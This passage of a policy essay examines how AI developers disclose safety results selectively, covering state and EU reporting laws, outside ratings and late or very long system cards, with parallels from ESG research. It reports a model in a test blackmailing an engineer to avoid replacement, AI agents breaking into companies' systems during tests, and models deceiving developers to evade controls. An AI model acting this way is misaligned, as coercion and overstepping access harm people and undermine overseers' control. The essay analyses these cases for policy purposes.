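
Readers can spot omissions only by comparing a developer's report with the developer's own promises, which can be loose. Developers can be penalized under the law for breaking their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to promise less.

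A similar problem affects the developer's knowledge of its own results. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a developer has to report only when it assesses risks, and no law sets how thorough the assessment must be, the developer has an incentive to skip it or do it badly. In Lyon and Maxwell's terms, such a rule could lower θ.

California's ban on false statements also covers materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a true report that leaves out a known bad result. Lyon and Maxwell call this kind of omission greenwash. But the ban exempts statements a developer made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so the attorney general would probably need evidence of what the company knew.

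Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but the law doesn't require developers to list tests they ran and never mentioned.

### Incidents and penalties in California

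A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. Because that report will not show which developer had which incident, it will not expose selective reporting by any of them.

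The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena examined whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. But it was hard to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the break-in. They also noted that officials often need the report to find out whether an incident meets such conditions.

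State officials reached the same conclusion more firmly. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a deputy director at the emergency office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Anthropic and Meta break-ins did not trigger the law either.

A wider definition alone would not have been enough, because the law does not require anyone to notify the organisation whose systems the agents entered. If the Medicare breach in Australia had counted, OpenAI, which had recorded it by 12 August, would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. But the report would have gone to an office in California, which could pass it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

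*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The current maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If the state caught one violation in ten, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, which is unlikely to deter a company that expects a worrying result to delay a major release. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might cost the company much more.

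### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The code comes closer to a fixed list than California's law does. Every signatory must assess four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer cannot replace a risk it finds embarrassing with another. It still chooses the tests for each risk and decides how much risk is acceptable, although it must justify that decision to the Commission's AI Office. The code also asks for random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, which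 makes it harder to show officials only flattering examples.

The AI Office receives the full framework and the full report on each model, while the public gets summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories must report serious incidents to officials within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. Outsiders may learn little about these reports. The Commission, for example, refused to give the date of OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

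The AI Act requires developers to publish one standard document, a summary of the content used to train the model, written on a European Commission template. The summary does not cover safety tests.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

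### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the law. That office could eventually specify more of what developers must report, which California's emergency office has little power to do.

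All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so shorter deadlines alone would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable.

Illinois passed its law in 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as sharing a template with the other two. Its main addition is an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Latham & Watkins report that the maximum fines are the same as in New York and that only the attorney general can pursue them.

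The state senate passed a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that gives more detail on how the audit would work. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make payment depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

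A developer cannot refuse to pay an auditor whose findings it dislikes, but it still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. Illinois adopted none of the main changes from the Gujarat trial, such as assigning auditors at random, so its audits may be closer to Gujarat's old system.

The audit also checks only whether a developer did what its framework and the law required, including publishing the results of its own assessments. This could reveal a test that the developer ran under its framework and left out of its report. But the developer may pass the audit without running a test that the framework never called for.

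### Compliance and enforcement so far

The first public allegation under California's law came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework was meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Disputes over what a developer promised are hard to settle when the developer writes its own rules and can later say they were ambiguous.

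In August the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and sued OpenAI in November. As of early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 or a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. New York's law was not yet in force, and Illinois's audits were more than a year away.

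The lack of penalties is weak evidence of whether the laws work. Developers could be complying, regulators could be unable to see violations, or the definitions could be so narrow that little conduct counts as a violation. Bauer-Kahan's remark suggests that even the legislators responsible for the law could not tell which.

Several people involved want the rules to specify more. In August OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, after its own break-in had fallen outside the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), supports the law's basic approach, in which developers design their own practices and the government verifies them. But it says California needs stronger evaluation of models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.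 On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

The states may not be free to go much further, because the federal government has opposed their attempts to regulate advanced AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. A developer that operates in several states and the EU may still prepare one set of documents for all of them. The most demanding rule could then shape what it tests everywhere, but not what it publishes. This is because the EU code calls for more testing than California does, but developers send most of the results to officials instead of publishing them.

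## Ratings and rankings by outsiders

Private raters can compare companies without waiting for a law. Few customers will read a 120-page system card, but most can see that one developer scored 46 and another 35. Low-scoring companies then have a reason to improve, even if the average company is under no pressure. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a good firm may escape campaigners by staying silent. Raters can make silence less attractive by giving a blank answer a score of zero.

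### Companies with poor environmental ratings

In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred American companies with environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that served socially minded investors. They expected a poor rating to have the most effect on companies that could improve cheaply or had the most to gain from improving. To test this, they tracked the toxic emissions that companies report to the Environmental Protection Agency.

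Companies with poor ratings later improved more than companies with better ratings or none. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries, where a bad environmental reputation does the most harm, and from companies inefficient enough to have cheap improvements available.

A company might get a poor rating after an unusually bad year and then return to normal regardless of the rating. Companies that plan to improve might also seek out raters. Chatterji and Toffel dealt with the second problem by using KLD's decision to expand its coverage, which gave many companies their first rating at a time they had not chosen. The first problem is harder to remove, because the poorly rated companies were dirtier to begin with. The study measured pollution rather than disclosure, so it doesn't show that a poor rating makes a company's reports more complete.

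KLD recorded "strengths" and "concerns" separately, and its criticism was more reliable than its praise. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel) found that the concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well. Companies with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years, but the strengths did not accurately predict either.

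Favorable ratings may even lead companies to do less good. BYU Marriott (2022) describes a study of 379 companies in the 1990s, which cut their charitable giving by about 25 percent after KLD rated their philanthropy highly. The researchers had expected the opposite, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022). Business philanthropy was more controversial then, and companies praised for it may have worried that shareholders would object to their money being given away. This resembles the brownwashing that Kim and Lyon found among electric utilities.

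### How far raters disagree

A poor rating does less damage if another rater gives the same company a good one. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six leading agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

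If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that a company in the top half of one agency's ratings has about a one in three chance of being in the bottom half of another's. For credit ratings, the chance is about one in twenty. The agencies agreed more about environmental matters (an average correlation of 0.53) than about governance (0.30).

To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories. Differences in measurement accounted for 56 percent of the disagreement. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Differences in the topics covered accounted for 38 percent, and in the weights for only 6 percent. In the invented system card earlier, changing the weights alone turned a selective report into the opposite, but ESG agencies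 would still disagree about most companies if they all adopted the same weights.

Some of the disagreement comes from each agency's overall opinion of a company. A company that got a good score from an agency in one category tended to get good scores from that agency in the others, and this effect explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores.

More disclosure does not necessarily make ratings clearer. The American Accounting Association's *Corporate ESG Disclosure Gives ESG Raters More Information to Disagree About* summarises a 2022 study which found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. Agencies can easily agree that a figure is missing, but once a company publishes it, they have to decide whether it is good.

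### Good scores without good performance

In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal report that ESG scores rise with the amount that companies choose to disclose but do not track their compliance records or actual carbon emissions. A company could therefore raise its score by disclosing more, without reducing its emissions.

Bams and van der Kroft (2026), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, reached a similar result for 9,130 companies in 77 countries. They separated what companies aspire to, such as policies and targets, from what they achieve, such as emissions and the absence of scandals. Ratings from four agencies followed the aspirations closely and the achievements only weakly. When a company's aspirations rose by one standard deviation, investors who had signed the United Nations' principles for responsible investment increased their holdings by 4.54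 percent, but they did not respond to changes in its achievements.

Bams and van der Kroft do not think good ratings based on a company's aspirations are a sign of greenwashing, because companies with higher aspirations tended to perform better in later years, especially on topics that investors watch closely, such as greenhouse gases. On this view, a good rating is a reasonable forecast of later performance. But the improvement can take a long time, and they looked at aspirations up to 15 years old. In the meantime, an investor cannot easily tell a company that is slowly changing from one that has only written policies.

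Companies can also influence their scores more directly. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) used monthly data from the agency Sustainalytics for 2009 to 2019. When the agency increased the weight on a criterion by one percentage point, companies' scores on that criterion rose in the same month by about 14 percent of a typical change. That is too fast for most real improvements.

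The higher scores did not predict fewer scandals, and there was little evidence that they predicted lower toxic releases over the next two years. The effect was strongest for criteria that measure preparedness, many of which a company can meet by drafting a policy. Sustainalytics also sent companies a draft of their rating and invited comments, which gave them a chance to dispute it.

Sustainalytics might have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. Scores did become more volatile in those months, but a change in scoring would not explain why they went up instead of down. Cornaggia and Cornaggia did not observe companies' conversations with the agency, so their evidence of influence is indirect.

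Investors usually pay ESG agencies, so companies cannot shop around for a generous rater as they can for a credit rating. But the agencies are not entirely independent of the companies they rate. ISS, for example, also sells companies advice on anticipating changes in norms, and a study that Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite found higher ratings for companies that shared a major shareholder with the agency.

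Standardising the ratings would not necessarily fix this. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose it because companies could more easily manipulate a fixed and imperfect measure. They also argue that the ratings, though noisy, contain real information, especially about share returns.

More recent evidence that ratings change companies' behaviour is less clear than Chatterji and Toffel's. In *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) found that a downgrade led to share returns about 2.4 percent lower than expected over the following year. But companies did not significantly change their capital spending, and they adjusted their practices only on governance, where a change such as revising board rules costs much less than replacing a furnace.

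### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored leading AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, its risks and the tests for them, and how people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the third average was 40.7 and that the previous year's progress had reversed.

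The 17-point fall is not a like-for-like comparison. In 2025 the index team changed the indicators for the first time, making several harder to satisfy, and scored a different set of companies. Two of the highest scorers in 2024 were not in the 2025 edition, and four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, so the change of companies accounts for nearly two thirds of the fall.

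The harder indicators probably explain some of the remaining six points, but not all of them. In 2024, for example, the model developer AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Among the nine companies, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16 despite the harder indicators, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

Companies also cooperated less. The share of contacted developers that submitted a report on their own practices fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose information the Stanford team gathered itself averaged 25. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. But declining to take part does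 not prove that a company is secretive. Anthropic submitted no report and scored 46, higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all submitted one.

The index openly measures disclosure, so the complaint that ESG ratings reward disclosure over performance does not apply to it. IBM's record score of 95 reflects how much it publishes, not how safe its models are. But every indicator is worth one point, so a developer can gain as much by explaining how long it keeps users' data as by publishing a worrying safety result. In Marquis and Toffel's terms, the index resembles the share of indicators a company reports, and a company that discloses selectively can score well on that measure.

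### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges safety practices as well as openness. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic again came first, with a C+, and led in five areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

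The grades are based on public documents and a survey that companies can decline to answer, so they don't reflect anything companies have not disclosed. By 3 June, the first of Anthropic's break-ins and the early warning signs inside OpenAI had occurred, but neither was public. The attack on Hugging Face happened about five weeks after the panel's evidence cutoff, during a test of the kind for which OpenAI had just earned the best grade.

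In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall is not due to technical difficulty.

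None of the 12 developers scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without a measurable test, and kept the right to decide for themselves whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues checked whether developers had made written commitments, but did not assess how good those commitments were or whether developers kept them. Their scores therefore have the same limit as ESG ratings that track companies' aspirations.

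The Transparency Index and the Safety Index rank companies fairly similarly. For the eight companies in both, the rank correlation is about 0.79, higher than between any two of the six ESG agencies. However, eight companies are too few to rely on, and both indexes draw on many of the same public documents, so they could contain the same mistakes. They differ most on DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety.

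### The raters' methods and independence

EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, complained in 2023 that the first Transparency Index distorted the idea of transparency. It argued that many indicators suited a company selling a product better than a research group releasing a model for anyone to use. In the 2025 results, the five developers with open models averaged 50 and the other eight averaged 35, which does not suggest a bias against openness. But all five open-model developers are companies, so the results do not show whether the index is unfair to research groups.

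Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the 2025 index, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states this on its first page, and adds that the team had finalised all scores before then and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead researcher on the index, independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

The Future of Life Institute has a more obvious stake, because it campaigns for stricter control of AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. It addresses this by leaving the grading to outside experts, who must justify their grades in writing. But the institute chooses the experts, and some of them are also campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who leads a group that advocates regulation. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential. If one of the seven graders gave a company an F instead of a C, the company's average would fall by 0.29 points, about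 the difference between a C+ and a C, and readers could not tell.

SaferAI graded developers against a framework that its own staff helped write, and the criteria favour the kind of formal risk management that the group promotes. This choice is defensible because other dangerous industries use similar methods, but a developer could reasonably object that nuclear power had decades to develop them. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so developers can identify exactly what they dispute.

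### Whether developers published more

The best evidence that an index changed disclosure comes from the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Transparency Index, which used the same 100 indicators. The table shows the scores of the six companies that all three editions covered.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (new indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
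| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

In 2024, developers released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They released it in reports they wrote for the index, so the index almost certainly caused them to publish it then. Wan and colleagues also say that companies set up internal processes for the purpose, though this is the raters' account of their own influence.

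Amazon and AI21, which had the lowest scores in 2023, improved most, while Meta and OpenAI, which had the highest, improved least. Similarly, in Chatterji and Toffel's study, poor ratings had the most effect on companies that could improve at low cost. Much of the new information was easy to publish. For example, several developers explained how they enforced their usage policies or stated that they had not used human labour to create training data. These facts are useful, but they would have embarrassed few companies.

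The gains did not last at Meta and OpenAI, which scored lower in 2025 than in 2023. The 2025 indicators were harder to meet, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for this kind of information anyway.

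The Safety Index provides weaker evidence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not complete its survey for the summer 2025 edition but did so that winter. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026, after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks to American and European legal deadlines that were approaching. xAI fell from fourth to seventh over the same period, so a poor grade did not affect every company in the same way.

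The institute also tells each company how it could raise its score with "relatively modest effort". Some of the advice, such as ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to override its safety advisers, would be hard to follow without changing how the company works. Companies could follow other advice, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, without changing much in practice, as companies seem to have done when Sustainalytics changed its weights.

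Neither index prevented developers from weakening their most important promises. The 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", yet Anthropic kept first place. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some frameworks became weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

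## Unclear wording, hard-to-read reports and late publication

Reporting rules and outside raters make it harder for a company to leave facts out, but the company can still obfuscate them, which means disclosing them in a form or place, or at a time, that makes readers likely to miss them. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2023) begins with a 1998 remark by the investor Warren Buffett, who suspected that an unscrupulous company sometimes does not want investors to understand "a subject it feels legally obligated to touch upon".

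Outsiders can do more about obfuscation than about omission. One patient reader can find an obscure fact in a report and tell everyone else, which is impossible if the report leaves the fact out. A company can also defend obfuscation more easily, because it can say that the information was there. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the activist has nothing to expose if a firm reports on both of its activities, however unclear the wording. Marquis and Toffel's selectivity score counts a figure in the last appendix the same as one on the first page.

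### How hard a report is to read

The most common measure of readability is the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

The result estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text in one reading. A score of 12 to 14 is ideal, and 18 or more counts as unreadable.

Suppose a company writes, "The plant leaked acid into the river in May. We fixed the pipe in June." The two sentences average 7.5 words and contain no long words, so the index is 3. The company could instead write, "During the reporting period, an unanticipated release of acidic material affected an adjacent waterway, and we subsequently implemented remedial measures." This sentence has 20 words, 11 of them (55%) long, so the index is 0.4 × (20 + 55) = 30.

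But the index doesn't measure how much a text tells the reader. "Some things did not go to plan. We have dealt with them" scores 2.4, better than the honest version.

Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, a draft of an article published in 2008, calculated the index for 55,719 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004. The average was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of *Wall Street Journal* editorials. Less profitable companies wrote reports that were only slightly harder to read. A company whose earnings were 11 percent of its assets scored about 0.05 lower than one that broke even, while the standard deviation across reports was 1.4.

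Li found a larger effect on future profits. Among profitable companies, profits were less likely to last at those with foggier reports. Companies at the 75th percentile for fog carried over about 5 cents less of each dollar of profit into the following year than those at the 25th. The link was stronger where executives held more unexercised share options, which gave them more to lose from a fall in the share price. Yet readability did not predict share returns over the next four years, so investors did not seem to be fooled. Li calls the benefit managers get from foggy reports a puzzle.

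Rules about style may have only a temporary effect. In 1998 American regulators began to require plain English in share prospectuses, and Li found that annual reports became easier to read soon afterwards. After 2002 they became harder to read than before the rule.

### Vague and optimistic language

Cho, Roberts and Patten (2010), in *The language of US corporate environmental disclosure*, used the DICTION software to score the environmental passages of annual reports for optimism and certainty. Companies with worse environmental performance used more optimistic and less certain language. If a company says it "hopes to make real progress", for example, the statement sounds positive but nobody can later prove it false.

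In *Reluctant Disclosure and Transparency*, Fabrizio and Kim (2019) studied companies' answers to CDP's questionnaire, covering about 1,000 submissions from more than 50 countries, according to Gabelli School's *Faculty Research*. Companies with more bad news to report used longer sentences and more jargon, and bad news lowered their ratings less when they wrote this way. Gabelli School suggests that CDP hesitates to penalise a company for something it cannot clearly interpret. Where a blank answer scores zero, a company with a poor record may therefore do better with a confusing answer than with a blank or clear one.

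*Strategic Environmental Deception* examines what companies say aloud, in conference calls with investors. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) covers 5,730 annual observations of American companies that had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, from 2002 to 2019. Its method has three steps:

1. Find each environmental word in a transcript and look at the ten words on either side.
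2. Add one point for each nearby word that earlier research linked to deception, such as a vague or impersonal term, and subtract one for each word linked to truthfulness.
3. Divide the total by the length of the call in thousands of words.

An 8,000-word call with three deceptive words and one truthful word near its environmental terms would score (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. The average score was −0.055, with a standard deviation of 0.227, so this call would be about 1.3 standard deviations more evasive than average.

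Companies that released more toxic chemicals per dollar of sales had modestly higher scores. A one-standard-deviation increase in pollution was associated with a score about 0.11 standard deviations higher. The score also rose with environmental penalties and disagreement among rating agencies, which suggests that it measures something real.

The strongest test uses the agency's additions to its list of toxic chemicals between 2011 and 2019. A company that had to report a newly listed chemical looked dirtier even if its pollution had not changed. These companies then spoke more evasively than similar unaffected companies. Requiring companies to report more figures can therefore make the surrounding language less clear. Kulset notes more generally in *Tone in climate disclosures* that firms under detailed reporting rules still choose how to frame and emphasise what they report.

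The link between pollution and evasive language appeared in calls before the 1 July deadline for reporting the previous year's releases, but it was not statistically significant in the second half of the year. This could mean that managers speak vaguely while nobody can check them. They might also be vague in spring because they do not yet have final figures, though this wouldn't fully explain why dirtier companies were vaguer.

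Attention from institutional investors did not make companies speak more plainly. The link was strong among companies with above-average institutional ownership and undetectable among the rest. *Strategic Environmental Deception* attributes this to institutional investors caring about a company's environmental story, which makes a good story more valuable. The paper uses "deceptive" to label a pattern of words, and its data do not show what managers intended.

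### Does a complex business need complex prose?

A chemical company with 40 plants has more to explain than a bakery, and a loss may take longer to explain than a profit. Counting long words alone cannot show whether a manager is hiding something or describing something difficult. Li acknowledges this, and *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges* notes that readability studies struggle to separate complicated language from other sources of complexity.

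Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, use the financial analysts who ask questions in conference calls as a benchmark. Analysts discuss the same business as the managers but have little reason to confuse anyone. Suppose the analysts on a call score 12 on the Fog index, and managers who face such analysts usually score 13. If the managers on this call score 16, the extra 3 points count as obfuscation and the other 13 as the complexity of the business.

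Investors were on more equal terms with one another where the part due to the business was larger, as if they had learned something useful, and on less equal terms where the extra part was larger. Arnold (2018), in a summary also called *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, estimates that obfuscation reduces liquidity, the ease of trading a company's shares, by as much as 12 percent. Huang and Bushee (2019), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, found that the extra part predicted weaker earnings growth, while the part due to the business predicted stronger growth.

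Technical language can also be the clearest for specialists. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise language helped experts exchange information in conference calls. A toxicologist would rather read "hexavalent chromium" than "a harmful metal", even though the chemical name raises the Fog index. The analysts' benchmark is therefore better than a simple count, but it assumes that analysts do not pick up the managers' jargon. If they do, the benchmark will count some obfuscation as information.

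### Releasing bad news when few people are watching

Most research on the timing of bad news concerns company profits, because researchers know exactly when companies announce them. *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) covers more than 120,000 announcements. Results were worse relative to analysts' forecasts when companies released them after trading hours, on Fridays, or on days when many other companies were reporting. On the busiest days, announcements received 12 percent fewer news articles, and people downloaded 30 percent fewer of the official filings.

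In any given year, 82 percent of companies move at least one announcement to a different weekday, usually for innocent reasons such as a scheduling conflict. This makes it hard to prove that any single company changed the day to hide its results.

The evidence on Friday earnings announcements is mixed. DellaVigna and Pollet, in *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that a negative surprise was 45 percent more likely on a Friday, and that more of the share price response came late. But deHaan and colleagues found no drop in attention on Fridays, and suggest that managers may be wrong about when attention falls. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, conclude that only announcements on Friday evenings are clearly opportunistic, partly because insiders traded on the news afterwards.

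Investors sometimes notice when companies time announcements to attract less attention. Share prices fell when companies merely scheduled an announcement for a Friday, presumably because investors expected bad news. This resembles the inference from silence in the unravelling argument, but it is based on timing.

### Where a fact appears

A company can also put a result in an appendix or surround it with minor figures. Li found that less profitable companies wrote longer annual reports, and the link was stronger for the notes to the accounts than for managers' discussion of the year. Longer notes give readers more to search through, though a company may also need them to explain a loss.

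Suppose a report contains one bad figure and a hurried reader looks at 10 figures chosen at random. The reader has a 50 percent chance of seeing the bad figure if the report has 20 figures, but only a 5 percent chance if it has 200. In Milgrom's model, the salesman picks the best facts for a buyer with limited attention. Here the company publishes everything, and the reader may miss the bad fact because they look at only some of the figures.

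Journalists and campaigners can expose a buried result, because only one of them has to find it. Burying results therefore works best on topics that no specialist follows.

### Late system cards

In 2025 several AI developers released models before the documents that described their safety tests. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, on 2 February and published its system card 23 days later. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published the first model card for it on 16 April. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

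Journalists and customers pay most attention to a model on its release day, so a late card probably gets fewer readers. By then many customers have also started using the model, and switching to another would take time. But the three cases do not show that the developers were hiding bad results. Testing that would require comparing late cards with ones published on time, as deHaan and colleagues compared announcements made at different times, and there are too few late cards for a convincing comparison.

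California's law changed developers' incentives in 2026 by requiring them to publish their release report no later than the model. A six-week delay could now lead to a fine if the law covers the model. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and both companies published system cards the same day.

### Long system cards

Model cards that are published on time have become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude 3, from March 2024, had about 40 pages. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had 122, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had more than 200. At 400 words a page and 250 words a minute, 200 pages take more than five hours to read, so a reporter with a deadline on release day cannot read the whole card carefully.

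Bad news in long reports has not always gone unnoticed, however. The Claude Opus 4 system card described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model, acting as a company's assistant, learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail him in 84 percent of runs. Reporters found this result among many others and published it on the day of release. A short card would probably have left it out.

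Li's second measure of difficulty, the number of words, would therefore be a poor way to rank system cards. It would rate the Claude Opus 4 card as much less transparent than Google's far shorter card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the Claude card told readers more about how the model could misbehave. Checking whether the worst results in the body of a card also appear in its opening summary would be more useful, and anyone could do it without access to the developer's records.

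The analysts' benchmark could also work for system cards, because outside groups such as METR sometimes test the same model and write their own reports. If the developer's account of a risk were much harder to follow than theirs, the complexity of the subject probably wouldn't explain the difference.

### Tests that change between models

Even when a result is clear, prominent and published on time, readers learn little from it if they can't compare it with the previous model's result. Suppose last year's model gave harmful answers to 10 percent of requests in a test, and this year's card reports 4 percent on a new test. If last year's model would have scored 2 percent on the new test, the new model is twice as likely to give a harmful answer on that test, even though the reported rate fell.

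Developers often have good reasons to change a test. Once models pass nearly every question, the test can no longer distinguish between them, and questions that leak into training data stop being useful. Developers can keep results comparable by running the old model on the new test and publishing both models' scores. OpenAI did this in its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, when it added harder tests of harmful content and reported earlier models' scores beside those of the new models. Anthropic was honest in warning readers about its capability scores for Claude Mythos Preview, but the warning did not help them compare those scores with public ones.

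Outsiders can rarely fill this gap themselves. Many of the tests are private, and developers eventually withdraw old models.

### Hedged conclusions

System cards contain many qualified conclusions, often saying that a model "does not appear" to have some dangerous ability. Some of this caution is necessary, because a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Such a card would score low on certainty by the measure Cho and colleagues used, but a developer that claimed certainty about these risks would mislead its readers.

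A qualified statement is more useful when the developer says what follows from it. Anthropic said it had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. Readers could see how much doubt was enough to change the company's behaviour. If a developer calls a risk "low" or "acceptable" in a card without saying what result would have made it high, it could use the same words for almost any result.

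## Selectivity that moves to what nobody checks

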